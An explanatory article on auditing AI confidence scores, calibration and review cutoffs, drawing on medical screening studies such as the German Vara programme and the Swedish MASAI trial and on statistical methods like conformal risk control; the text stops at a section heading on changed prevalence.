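# Independent auditing of AI confidence cutoffs and calibration after deployment

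## Confidence scores, calibration and the cutoff for human review

Many AI systems sort cases such as medical images, photographs of faces or posts on an online platform. They often give each case a confidence score, which their developers present as a measure of how sure the system is or how likely some outcome is. An organisation that uses such a system can seldom have a person review every case, so someone picks a cutoff score. A person reviews the cases on one side of the cutoff, while the system closes the rest or passes them on with less scrutiny, and these count as cleared.

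The safety of letting the system clear cases depends on how many of those cases are truly positive (a cancer, a forbidden post). The miss rate is the share of all truly positive cases that the system clears. Calculating it requires a label, the verified outcome, for each case, but cleared cases often have none because nobody looked at them again.

### One case, from image to cutoff

In Germany's breast screening programme, each woman has four X-ray images taken, and two radiologists read them independently. From July 2021 to February 2023, twelve screening sites also used a commercial system, Vara MG. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women through screening. The software scores each image, combines the results with those from any earlier images of the woman, and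 gives the examination a number from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). Vara runs separate models tuned for high sensitivity and high specificity, each with its own cutoff.

If the first model's score is low enough, a "normal" tag appears beside the examination in the radiologist's worklist. If the second model's score is high enough, the examination has a "safety net". If the radiologist then calls it unsuspicious, the software shows an alert, marks the suspect region and asks for a second look. Examinations that meet neither condition get no mark. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and triggered the safety net for 1.5%.

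When a cutoff flags high-risk cases for review, the reviewer can catch its false alarms. Among women in the German programme whose radiologists used the software, the safety net triggered 3,959 times. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer. Errors go unnoticed if a cutoff clears low-risk cases, because nobody has a reason to reopen them. Radiologists found the software's errors in the German programme only because they still read the examinations it tagged as normal, though faster (a median of 16 seconds, against 30 for unmarked ones). There were 45 confirmed cancers among the 262,055 tagged examinations. The programme found 2,881 cancers in total, so the software missed about 1.6%. That is probably too low, because a cancer that the software tagged as normal and the radiologists also overlooked is in neither count until it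 causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening.

In the English NHS, software clears some patients without a second reader. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, analyses photographs of skin lesions that a GP has referred as possible cancers. According to NICE, the body that evaluates treatments and technologies for the NHS, a "benign" label discharges the person from the urgent cancer pathway with advice on what to watch for, while a "pre-cancer" or "cancer" label sends the case to a dermatologist. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, DERM could discharge around 30% of cases. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, a small check on NHS skin referrals, gives an idea of what a second reader can catch. Dermatologists reviewed 311 patients for whom the software had suggested a diagnosis, and four whose lesions it had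 deemed benign proved to have cancer.

Systems built for the same task can differ widely in the share of cases they clear. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, compared 11 studies of software that clears normal chest X-rays and found that the share cleared ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. The software in the British study at the low end missed 13 of 3,307 abnormal images, while the software in the Indian study at the high end missed 1,011 of 3,033, a third of them. The British images came from hospital patients and the Indian ones from the general population, so the cutoff alone does not explain the gap.

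### Where scores come from

Most systems that read medical images are classifiers, neural networks that assign an input to one of several classes. The last layer of the network produces a raw number $z_k$ for each class $k$, called a logit, which can take any value. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into scores:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities, but the formula does not guarantee that they match how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network of a 2016 design on the same image collection. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The new one was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. According to the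 paper, this is partly because a large network soon classifies nearly all its training images correctly, and training can then reduce the error measure further only by pushing the scores closer to 1. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of large networks were both highly accurate and well calibrated. A buyer cannot tell from the type of model whether its scores are well calibrated.

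Some products report the score of whichever class the network picked, and others report the score of the bad outcome, such as malignancy. A lesion that a two-class network rates 95% benign scores 0.95 under the first convention and 0.05 under the second. Confusing the two can reverse a cutoff's effect, so that a rule meant to flag lesions that are probably malignant flags this one.

Developers can also derive scores from agreement among several models. For example, a developer trains ten networks from different random starting points and runs each case through all of them. If nine classify a lesion as benign, the score is 0.9. This score is the share of networks that agree, which may differ from how often they are right, because networks trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

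Face matching software uses a neural network to turn each face image into a long list of numbers, then computes how close two lists are. The resulting similarity score is not a probability, even when a vendor displays it as a percentage. The chance that two similar images show the same person also depends on factors outside the images, such as how many faces the database holds and whether it includes the person sought.

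A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A high probability for "yes" means that "yes" is a likely continuation of the text, which doesn't necessarily make it the correct answer. A user can also ask the model how confident it is, but a reply of "90%" is more generated text, and nothing in the mechanism ties it to how often the model is right. Any of these numbers can still serve as a confidence score, and comparing it with outcomes shows whether it behaves like a probability of being correct.

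### Discrimination and calibration

A score's usefulness depends on two properties, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones, whatever their numerical values. Calibration is how closely the scores match observed frequencies. If the scores are calibrated, about 20% of the cases scored 20% turn out positive. Formally, a risk score $S$ for an outcome $Y$ is calibrated if $P(Y=1 \mid S=s)=s$ for every value $s$.

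The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It is the share of all possible pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the positive case has the higher score. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example below shows ten invented cases with scores from two invented models. Model B's scores are model A's divided by ten.

| Case | Outcome | Model A | Model B |
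|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | negative | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 2 | negative | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 3 | negative | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 4 | negative | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| 5 | negative | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| 6 | positive | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 7 | positive | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| 8 | positive | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| 9 | positive | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| 10 | positive | 0.90 | 0.090 |

Both models rank perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If a hospital clears every case with an estimated risk below 10%, it clears only case 1 with model A and misses no positives, but with model B it clears all ten cases and misses all five positives. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point with a real model, ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but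 the estimates would then be too low to support advanced surgery even for a woman at extreme risk.

The crudest check of calibration, called calibration-in-the-large, compares the average score with the overall share of positives. Where half the cases are positive, Model A's average of 0.45 is close, but Model B's average of 0.045 is far too low. When Van Calster and colleagues applied ADNEX to 894 women in a later study, there were 23% more malignant tumours than the scores implied, although the AUROC was a strong 0.91.

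An average can come out right while the individual scores are too extreme or too timid. The calibration slope measures this spread. The analyst fits the regression

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(S), \qquad \text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and reads off the slope $\beta$, which is ideally 1. (With $\beta$ held at 1, the fitted $\alpha$ is the calibration intercept, ideally 0, another measure of calibration-in-the-large.) A slope below 1 points to scores that are too extreme. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative risk scores*, give the example of a model that predicts nearly 100% where the observed risk is 75%, and nearly 0% where it is 25%. A slope above 1 points to timid scores. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 and an intercept of 0.81: the spread was about right, and the level was too low. The slope does not suffice by itself, since a model can have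 a slope of exactly 1 and still be wrong everywhere by the same shift. Even so, Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020*, found that 17 of 33 validation papers used it as their only measure of calibration.

A calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, gives more detail. It plots the observed share of positives against the score, either in groups of cases or as a smoothed line. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, whereas the ADNEX curve lay almost entirely above it. These curves need a lot of data. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without.

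Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the curve down to one number. It sorts $n$ cases into $M$ bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the observed share of positives in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its number of cases:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed share}(B_m)-\text{average score}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

For model A, take three bins of equal width. The lowest holds cases 1 to 4, with an average score of 0.15 and no positives, a gap of 0.15. The middle one holds cases 5 to 7, with an average of 0.50 and two positives in three, a gap of 0.17. The top one holds cases 8 to 10, with an average of 0.80 and nothing but positives, a gap of 0.20. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.17 + 0.3 × 0.20, or about 0.17. (Guo and colleagues use the score of the predicted class and the share of correct predictions instead, but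 the arithmetic is the same.)

ECE depends on how the scores are binned. With a single bin, model A's ECE falls to 0.05, because scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low; with ten bins it rises to 0.25. ECE is also a weak guide to cutoffs because it averages over the whole range of scores, while a cutoff sits at one point. Suppose a screening tool gives nearly everyone a 1% risk when the true risk is 3%. Its ECE is about 0.02, which looks excellent, but a 2% cutoff would clear nearly everyone even though their true risk is above it.

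A score can also look calibrated overall while being too high for one group and too low for another. Subgroup calibration is stricter because it requires the score to be calibrated within each group. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to report calibration for key subgroups, such as ethnic groups and regions. This is hard to do for small groups. NHS England recommends that a clinician check every DERM result for patients with black or brown skin during a three-year trial period, because few of the cases so far have come from these patients, although DERM's performance for them has looked similar.

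These checks are still uncommon in published research. In *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, Gulyás-Oldal, Gálóczi and colleagues (2026) appraised 80 studies of AI models for managing antibiotic resistance. Every study reported discrimination, but only 23% assessed calibration, and none of the 18 deep-learning studies did, even though the sample favoured better-validated work.

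### When a cutoff needs calibrated scores

A cutoff can still work when a model's scores are poorly calibrated. Model B's scores are poor estimates of probability, but a hospital that tested the model on its own labelled cases would find that a cutoff of 0.045 clears all five negatives and misses no positives. A cutoff chosen this way is a fixed operating point. It is based on the results measured at that score, so the scale could just as well run from 0 to 1,000. Vara's developer chose its cutoffs this way, using separate past German data to set them so that about 60% of examinations would get the normal tag and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. This did not require a score of 0.02 to mean a 2% risk.

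However, such a cutoff is validated only for one model and the population that supplied the test cases. Vara's models changed three times during the German study. A new model can put its scores on a different scale, which makes the old cutoff unreliable until someone tests it again. A change in the population can also make the cutoff unreliable, even if the model stays the same.

Other cutoffs treat the score as an actual probability. A doctor might reason that a risk below 2% does not justify a biopsy, and clear every patient who scores lower. Such a cutoff reflects a judgement about harms. Acting at a risk of $t$ means accepting up to $(1-t)/t$ needless interventions for each needed one: 49 at a cutoff of 2%, and 9 at the 10% that clinicians often use for ADNEX. This reasoning fails if patients who score 2% do not have a 2% risk. For the women in the ADNEX study, the intercept of 0.81 implies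 that the true odds of cancer were on average about 2.2 times the predicted odds. If that held near the cutoff, a predicted risk of 10% meant an actual risk of about 20%, and a surgeon who believed she was accepting up to nine needless operations per cancer was accepting only up to about four.

Van Calster and colleagues (2019) report a larger example, a test of two British heart-risk models in two million patients. The models had nearly the same AUROC, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary cutoff of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A comparison of AUROCs alone would have favored NICE Framingham, even though using it would lead to overtreatment.

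### Who does the checking

The developer has the model and the scores, and it usually proposes the cutoff. Vara, for instance, monitored its predictions live throughout the German study. But a developer tends to lack labels, because patients get their diagnoses elsewhere. Skin Analytics offers the NHS a lower price per referral if hospitals send back the biopsy results of lesions that DERM has assessed.

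The deploying organisation (a hospital, a police force, a platform) is closer to the outcomes and sees the people who come back, but it may see only the label that the software displays, not the underlying score. It also has a stake in the answer, because it adopted the system to save work.

An outside auditor neither built nor operates the system, though the builder or operator may pay for the audit. In practice, checks are often only partly independent. The German study lists Vara among its authors' affiliations. Hospitals and Skin Analytics collect the data on DERM together, and the company submits the evidence to NICE, which will review it after three years. NHS England has said it will set up an independent data oversight group to advise on what to measure and how to design the studies.

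The developer's test data may be enough to show whether a cutoff was sound at release. Checking whether it is still sound for the people the system handles today is harder because it requires recent labels, including labels for cases the system closed. If the cutoff is no longer sound, who could detect this besides the company that sells the system and the organisation that relies on it?

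## How a cutoff is chosen and tested before release

Whoever sets a cutoff decides how many missed cases to accept to save reviewers' time. Developers usually choose the cutoff before release, using past cases with known labels. Some assign numerical weights to errors and reviews, some fix a miss rate, and some work back from the number of cases reviewers can handle.

### Weighing an error against a review

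In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when an automatic classifier should decline to decide. His rule sends a case to a person if the expected cost of an automatic error is higher than the cost of a review. Take a system that can only clear cases or pass them on. Let $R$ be the cost of a review and $M$ the cost of clearing a positive case. If a case has probability $p$ of being positive, clearing it costs $pM$ on average. Reviewing it costs $R$, assuming for now that reviewers make no mistakes. Review is the cheaper option when

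$$pM > R, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{R}{M}$$

and the cutoff is therefore $R/M$.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a radiologist's reading costs £10 ($R$) and a missed abnormality costs £2,000 on average ($M$), counting harm to the patient and later treatment. The cutoff is $R/M$, or 0.5%. For a patient with a 0.2% risk, clearing the case costs £4 on average, less than a reading, so the system should clear it. For a patient with a 2% risk, clearing costs £40 on average, so a radiologist should look. If radiologists miss a share $r$ of the positive cases they see, the average cost of reviewing a patient with risk $p$ is $R + prM$, and the cutoff rises to $R/\bigl(M(1-r)\bigr)$. If they miss a quarter, the cutoff becomes 0.67%, and fewer cases go to review because each review catches less.

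Chow's rule also covers systems that can close a case as either positive or negative. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assigns a loss of 1 to either kind of error and a loss of $c$ to a review. The system answers "positive" if $p$ is above $1-c$ and "negative" if $p$ is below $c$, and a person reviews everything in between. At $c = 0.2$, people review the cases with $p$ between 20% and 80%. If $c$ is above 0.5, no case is worth reviewing, because picking the more likely of two classes is wrong at most half the time.

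The same paper points out that the rule does not need exact probabilities everywhere. At $c = 0.2$, it makes no difference whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96. But errors in the score matter near the cutoff, as they did with ADNEX's low estimates of cancer risk. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs badly when probability estimates are far off, and proposed separate cutoffs for each class. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) credits Tortorella with another remedy, which is to choose the cutoffs from the ROC curve. Like the cutoffs Vara's developer chose, these do not need calibrated scores.

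*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of the rule that allows the cost of a review to vary from case to case. $M$ is harder to supply than the cost of a review, since few hospitals would put a price on a missed cancer.

### Fixing the miss rate or the workload

A developer can set a maximum miss rate instead of deciding how to weigh misses against false alarms. The developer scores a set of labelled positive cases and sets the cutoff low enough that no more than, say, 1% of them fall below it. The cutoff then determines the workload.

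A Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), measured this trade-off on X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals. Two thoracic radiologists labelled 1,231 of them "remarkable" and 730 "unremarkable". AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* identifies the software as Annalise Enterprise CXR, which normally reports individual findings. For the study, its maker scaled the scores for 85 remarkable findings and used the highest as the score for the whole image. The results below are given as sensitivity, which is 100% minus the miss rate, and specificity, the share of negative cases that the system correctly clears. The numbers of misses are calculated from these rates.

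| Sensitivity | Specificity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 179 | about 1 |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 344 | about 12 |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 385 | about 25 |

Moving from the strictest cutoff to the middle one spares radiologists about 176 readings and adds about 11 misses, or about 16 readings spared for each extra miss. The next step spares only about 53 readings and adds about 12 misses, or about four readings for each extra miss. A hospital that chooses the 98.0% cutoff over the 99.0% one implicitly sets $M$, the value of avoiding a miss, at no more than about four readings.

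A miss rate also gives a missed tumour the same weight as a missed trivial finding. To compare how serious the mistakes were, the Danish researchers set the cutoff so that the software missed as many remarkable X-rays as the original radiology reports had, 158 of 1,231. A radiologist then graded the misses without knowing which were the software's. He judged 27 of the software's misses and 14 of the reports' to be critical, meaning that he would have phoned the referring doctor at once or made sure that someone followed up the finding. To match or improve on the reports' rate of critical misses, the software needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4%, although the reports' own sensitivity was 87.2%. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), the study's lead author, Louis Plesner, suggests that this is because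 radiologists read an image in light of the patient's situation and the software does not. Software with the same overall miss rate as radiologists may therefore do more harm.

The definition of a positive case affects all these figures. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, note that radiologists have no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray. If an old, harmless scar counts as abnormal, the software has to send the image to a radiologist or be marked as having missed an abnormality. If such scars count as normal, the same software with the same cutoff correctly clears more cases and looks safer.

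A department can also set its cutoff by how many X-rays its staff can read. If they can read only four-fifths, the department sorts the X-rays by score and clears the lowest fifth. With the Danish patients, this would put the cutoff near the 98.0% one, with a miss rate of about 2%, whether or not the department found that rate acceptable.

The breast screening software Transpara has a score designed for this kind of planning. Its maker set the scale, from 1 to 10, so that roughly a tenth of examinations would get each score. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial, two radiologists read each examination with a score of 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. A clinic using this rule could expect to read about a tenth of its examinations twice. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 7.2% scored 10 in the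 trial. An equal error in the other direction would have meant more double readings than the clinic had planned for.

### Testing on cases that did not determine the cutoff

A cutoff looks better on the cases used to set it than on new ones. Suppose a developer has 100 positive cases and sets the cutoff at their lowest score, clearing everything below it. The miss rate on those 100 cases is zero. A new positive case from the same population is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 101, so it has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring lowest and being missed. The true miss rate is about 1% on average, with roughly a 5% chance that it exceeds 3%. The developer needs a second set of cases to measure the true miss rate.

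Published studies often skip this step. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) ran Lunit INSIGHT CXR on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. At the maker's recommended cutoff, which was meant for finding abnormalities, the software classified 753 X-rays as normal, and 28 of these had urgent findings such as a suspected tumour. At a more conservative cutoff, it classified 314 as normal, including four with urgent findings. The researchers had set this second cutoff to keep 95% of the study's abnormal X-rays with radiologists, so the 95% in their results follows from how they set the cutoff. The cutoffs in the Danish table also come from that study's own patients. Plesner told RSNA that a hospital should try one of them prospectively before anyone recommends wide use.

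Testing a cutoff that the maker has already fixed avoids choosing and testing it on the same patients. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* tested the chest X-ray software hChestXR at its preset cutoff of 50 on 920 patients, none of whom had influenced that cutoff. However, the software did not give access to scores of 50 or below, so the researchers could judge the cutoff of 50 but could not check calibration or find out whether 40 would have been better.

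The number of positive cases limits what a test can prove. Suppose the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. If it were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no miss among $n$ independent positive cases would be at most $0.99^n$. The developer needs enough cases to bring this down to 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

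That requires 299 positive cases with no misses. If 2% of patients are positive, the developer needs about 15,000 patients, all with verified labels, to find that many. To show the same for a group that makes up 5% of patients, the developer would need about 300,000.

A single miss raises the requirement to 473 positive cases. Even software with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. A developer who expects an occasional miss should plan for a larger sample from the start, because adding cases after a failure until the software passes invalidates the 95% confidence level.

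The calculation also helps with reading published results. The conservative cutoff in the Dutch study missed none of 19 critical X-rays, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of almost 15%. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested ChestLink on images from 1,529 patients. The radiology news site AuntMinnie describes ChestLink as designed to report normal X-rays without any radiologist. Its output was already either "high confidence normal" or not, so the researchers had no cutoff to tune. ChestLink missed one of 617 critical X-rays, a sample large enough to put the miss rate for critical cases below 1%. It missed ten of all 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a rate of 0.9%, with a confidence interval that reaches 1.7%.

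According to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), the critical miss was a faint pneumonia that the original radiology report had also overlooked, and the other nine X-rays had minor findings such as an extra rib. This caution meant that ChestLink saved little work, clearing 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%), or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study.

The miss rate depends only on positive cases, so developers can measure it by collecting those cases on purpose instead of waiting for them to turn up among thousands of healthy patients, provided that the sample contains the right mix of them. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports on an AI system that scored past mammograms from 1 to 10. Of 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 92.7% scored 10, compared with only 40.0% of 305 interval cancers, which came to light between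 screening rounds. A cutoff at 10 therefore has a miss rate of 7% if the sample contains only cancers found at screening and about 20% if it contains both kinds, so a developer whose labels come only from radiologists' own screening findings will underestimate the miss rate.

A software update can change the miss rate even if the cutoff stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a mammography system. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, compared with 87.1% for the older version. This update helped, but checking only that the cutoff was still 10 would not have revealed a change for the worse.

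### Cutoffs with a statistical guarantee

A developer can choose a cutoff on one set of cases and test it on another. If the cutoff fails, however, choosing a new one and testing it on the same cases makes the result unreliable. Several methods avoid this problem by accounting statistically for the number of cutoffs tried.

Selection with guaranteed risk comes from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The user supplies a finished classifier, a confidence score, a labelled sample, a target error rate such as 1%, and a tolerated chance of failure such as 5%. The method then works as follows:

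1. It sorts the sample by confidence and tries a cutoff in the middle.
2. It counts the errors among the cases on the confident side and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate there.
3. If the bound is below the target, it tries a less strict cutoff. Otherwise it tries a stricter one.
4. It repeats this, halving the range each time, and returns the final cutoff with its bound.

Each attempt adds another chance that a cutoff passes by luck, so the method divides the 5% allowed chance of failure equally among the attempts. With 10,000 cases there are 14 attempts, so each bound can have a failure chance of only about 0.36%. If there are no errors, the method needs 561 confident cases to establish an error rate below 1%, compared with 299 for a single test of a fixed cutoff.

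The error rate in this method is the share of errors among the cases that the system handles by itself. When positives are rare, a system can meet a low error target and still have a dangerously high miss rate. For example, if 2% of patients have a disease, a system that clears everybody meets a 2% error target but has a miss rate of 100%.

*Learn then Test* (2021) can control the miss rate directly. The developer lists candidate cutoffs and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its miss rate is above the target. The test calculates how likely so few misses would be if the hypothesis were true. After correcting for multiple testing, the developer can choose the passing cutoff that clears the most cases. If the developer fixes the order in advance, starting with the strictest cutoff and stopping at the first failure, each test can use the full 5% significance level.

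With 1,000 positive cases and a target miss rate of at most 1%, a cutoff that only just meets the target would miss ten cases on average. To claim with 95% confidence that a cutoff misses at most 1% of positive cases in the population, the developer can accept no more than four misses in the sample, or 0.4%. A true miss rate of 1% would produce four or fewer misses only 2.9% of the time, but it would produce five or fewer 6.6% of the time, which is above the 5% limit.

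*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a weaker promise and clears more cases. It generalises conformal prediction, a technique that attaches to each case a set of possible answers and limits how often the true answer falls outside the set. For a miss rate, the procedure takes $n$ positive cases and moves the cutoff as far as it can while

$$\frac{\text{misses}+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the target. The added 1 treats the next, unseen case as if the system were going to miss it. With 1,000 positive cases and a target of 1%, the formula allows nine misses, compared with four under *Learn then Test*. With 99 cases it allows none.

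Conformal risk control keeps the miss rate at or below 1% only on average over all the samples a developer might have drawn, so the cutoff chosen from any one sample can have a higher rate. With nine misses in 1,000, there is a 46% chance that the chosen cutoff's true miss rate is above 1%, though usually not far above. A good average may be enough for a company that fits separate cutoffs at hundreds of hospitals, but the 95% version is more useful to a single hospital.

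*Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025) applies conformal risk control to radiotherapy. Before treatment, staff measure whether the machine delivers the planned dose, and a plan fails if fewer than 95% of the measured points match the plan. A model that predicts this percentage could make some of the measurements unnecessary. The paper counts an error when the model's whole predicted range is above 95% but the true figure is below, and it uses conformal risk control to limit how many failing plans are missed this way.

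All three methods assume that future cases resemble the test cases. Conformal risk control formally requires exchangeability, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering of the cases. In practice, it should be impossible to tell from the data which cases came from the test and which came later. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) lists exchangeability among the method's main limits, along with the requirement that the error measure never improve as the cutoff gets looser. A hospital that buys a new scanner, or a developer that tests on one country's patients and sells to another's, violates this condition, and the procedure gives no warning. The guarantee also applies only to cases overall, so a 1% miss rate can hide a 5% rate in a small group.

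These methods accept almost any number as a score, including a language model's stated confidence in its own answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that risk control works however poor the underlying model is. But if the score is uninformative, the only safe cutoff lets very few answers through. If a model attaches "90%" to nearly every answer, right or wrong, a cutoff can only let through nearly all of them or nearly none. A high mark on a medical exam shows that a model is often right, but not that its confidence drops when it is wrong. A clinic that wants low confidence to trigger a review would have to test for that drop on its own tasks. For free-text answers, clinicians would first have to agree on what counts as an error.

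### A randomised trial of a cutoff

Most of the studies above apply software to old images to estimate what would have happened if it had been used. The MASAI trial tested a cutoff on women whose care depended on it. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening in which Transpara's score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Radiologists reading examinations in the second group also saw the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas.

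The trial included a safety check, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The researchers could have stopped the trial after 80,000 women if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000, compared with about 5 in ordinary screening. The rate was 6.1. In the full trial, Hernström and colleagues reported that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, and that the AI group required 44.2% fewer readings.

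Screening can find more cancers without missing fewer, because some of the tumours it finds would never have caused trouble. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers over two years, which provides labels that screening cannot. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

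ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presented the ratio as a 12% reduction. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so chance could explain the difference. The trial had set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. It covered one country, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. It also tested the cutoff together with the scores and marks that radiologists saw, which makes it impossible to say how much each contributed.

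MASAI provides no evidence for clearing examinations unread, because a radiologist looked at every one, but its interim data give some idea of what would happen. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, 30,464 in the AI group had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them. Clearing their examinations automatically would have removed about three-quarters of the AI group's examinations from the reading list, but it would have missed at least those six cancers, 2.5% of the 244 found at screening in that group.

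### Silent running and the people behind the cutoff

Without running a trial, a hospital can test the software silently before relying on it. The software scores each incoming case, but nobody sees the scores. Afterwards the hospital compares the scores with the outcomes and counts the positive cases that the software would have cleared. Because staff handled every case in the usual way, those cases have labels and the test left no patient worse off.

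A silent run uses the hospital's own patients and machines, so it can catch problems that the developer's data could not contain. It also shows how many cases a cutoff would send to reviewers each day and how often the software produces no score. In MASAI, the software produced no score for 0.7% of the AI group's examinations, which then went to two readers. Plesner and colleagues proposed a related step for chest X-rays, a larger prospective study in which radiologists still review the images that the software reports by itself.

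A department that runs the software silently on 100 cases a day, 2% of them positive, needs about 150 days to collect 299 positive cases, plus the wait for their labels. As in the German screening programme, the count leaves out tumours that both the staff and the software miss.

A silent run also can't show how people will act once they see the scores, which affects how well the whole system works. If software clears 1% of positive cases by mistake and reviewers overlook 12.8% of the rest, as the original reports did in the Danish study of 1,961 patients, together they miss 13.7%. The cutoff accounts for only one percentage point of that, so tightening it further would hardly help.

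Reviewers dismiss some of the software's flags. In the MASAI trial, the software gave an extra warning for the roughly 1% of examinations with the highest scores, and radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 38.9%. At the interim analysis, 136 of the 189 women recalled from this group had cancer, so the warnings were worth attention. The final results suggest that the radiologists' selectiveness did no harm overall, and it kept false alarms down. A developer who assumed that every flagged cancer leads to a recall would still have overestimated the benefit.

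When most flags are wrong, reviewing them mainly means dismissing false alarms. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 X-rays with their written reports and flagged 5,289 disagreements. An outside radiologist reviewed them at about three seconds each and found 47 that mattered, fewer than one in a hundred. He had a purpose-built tool and could dismiss most flags at a glance. A tired radiologist at the end of a shift may dismiss the 47 as well, and a test that assumes perfect review would not count those misses.

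Removing the easy cases also changes the radiologists' work. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who no longer see normal X-rays may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that reading only difficult images is more tiring and makes mistakes more likely. They suggest more frequent breaks and mixing some normal X-rays back into the list. MASAI's designers tried to make use of this kind of influence by showing radiologists the risk scores. They hoped readers would be more vigilant with high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms with low-risk ones. The false-positive rate stayed at about 1.5%, but Lång and colleagues caution that reliance on the software could grow over time.

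## Why a tested cutoff fails in another population

After a cutoff passes its tests, diseases become more or less common, hospitals buy new scanners and treatments improve. Any of these changes can alter how often the predicted event occurs in patients with a score of 2%. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, call the result calibration drift, a growing gap between predicted and observed event rates. The same gap can appear immediately when a developer sells a system to a hospital unlike the one that supplied its test data.

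### Changed prevalence

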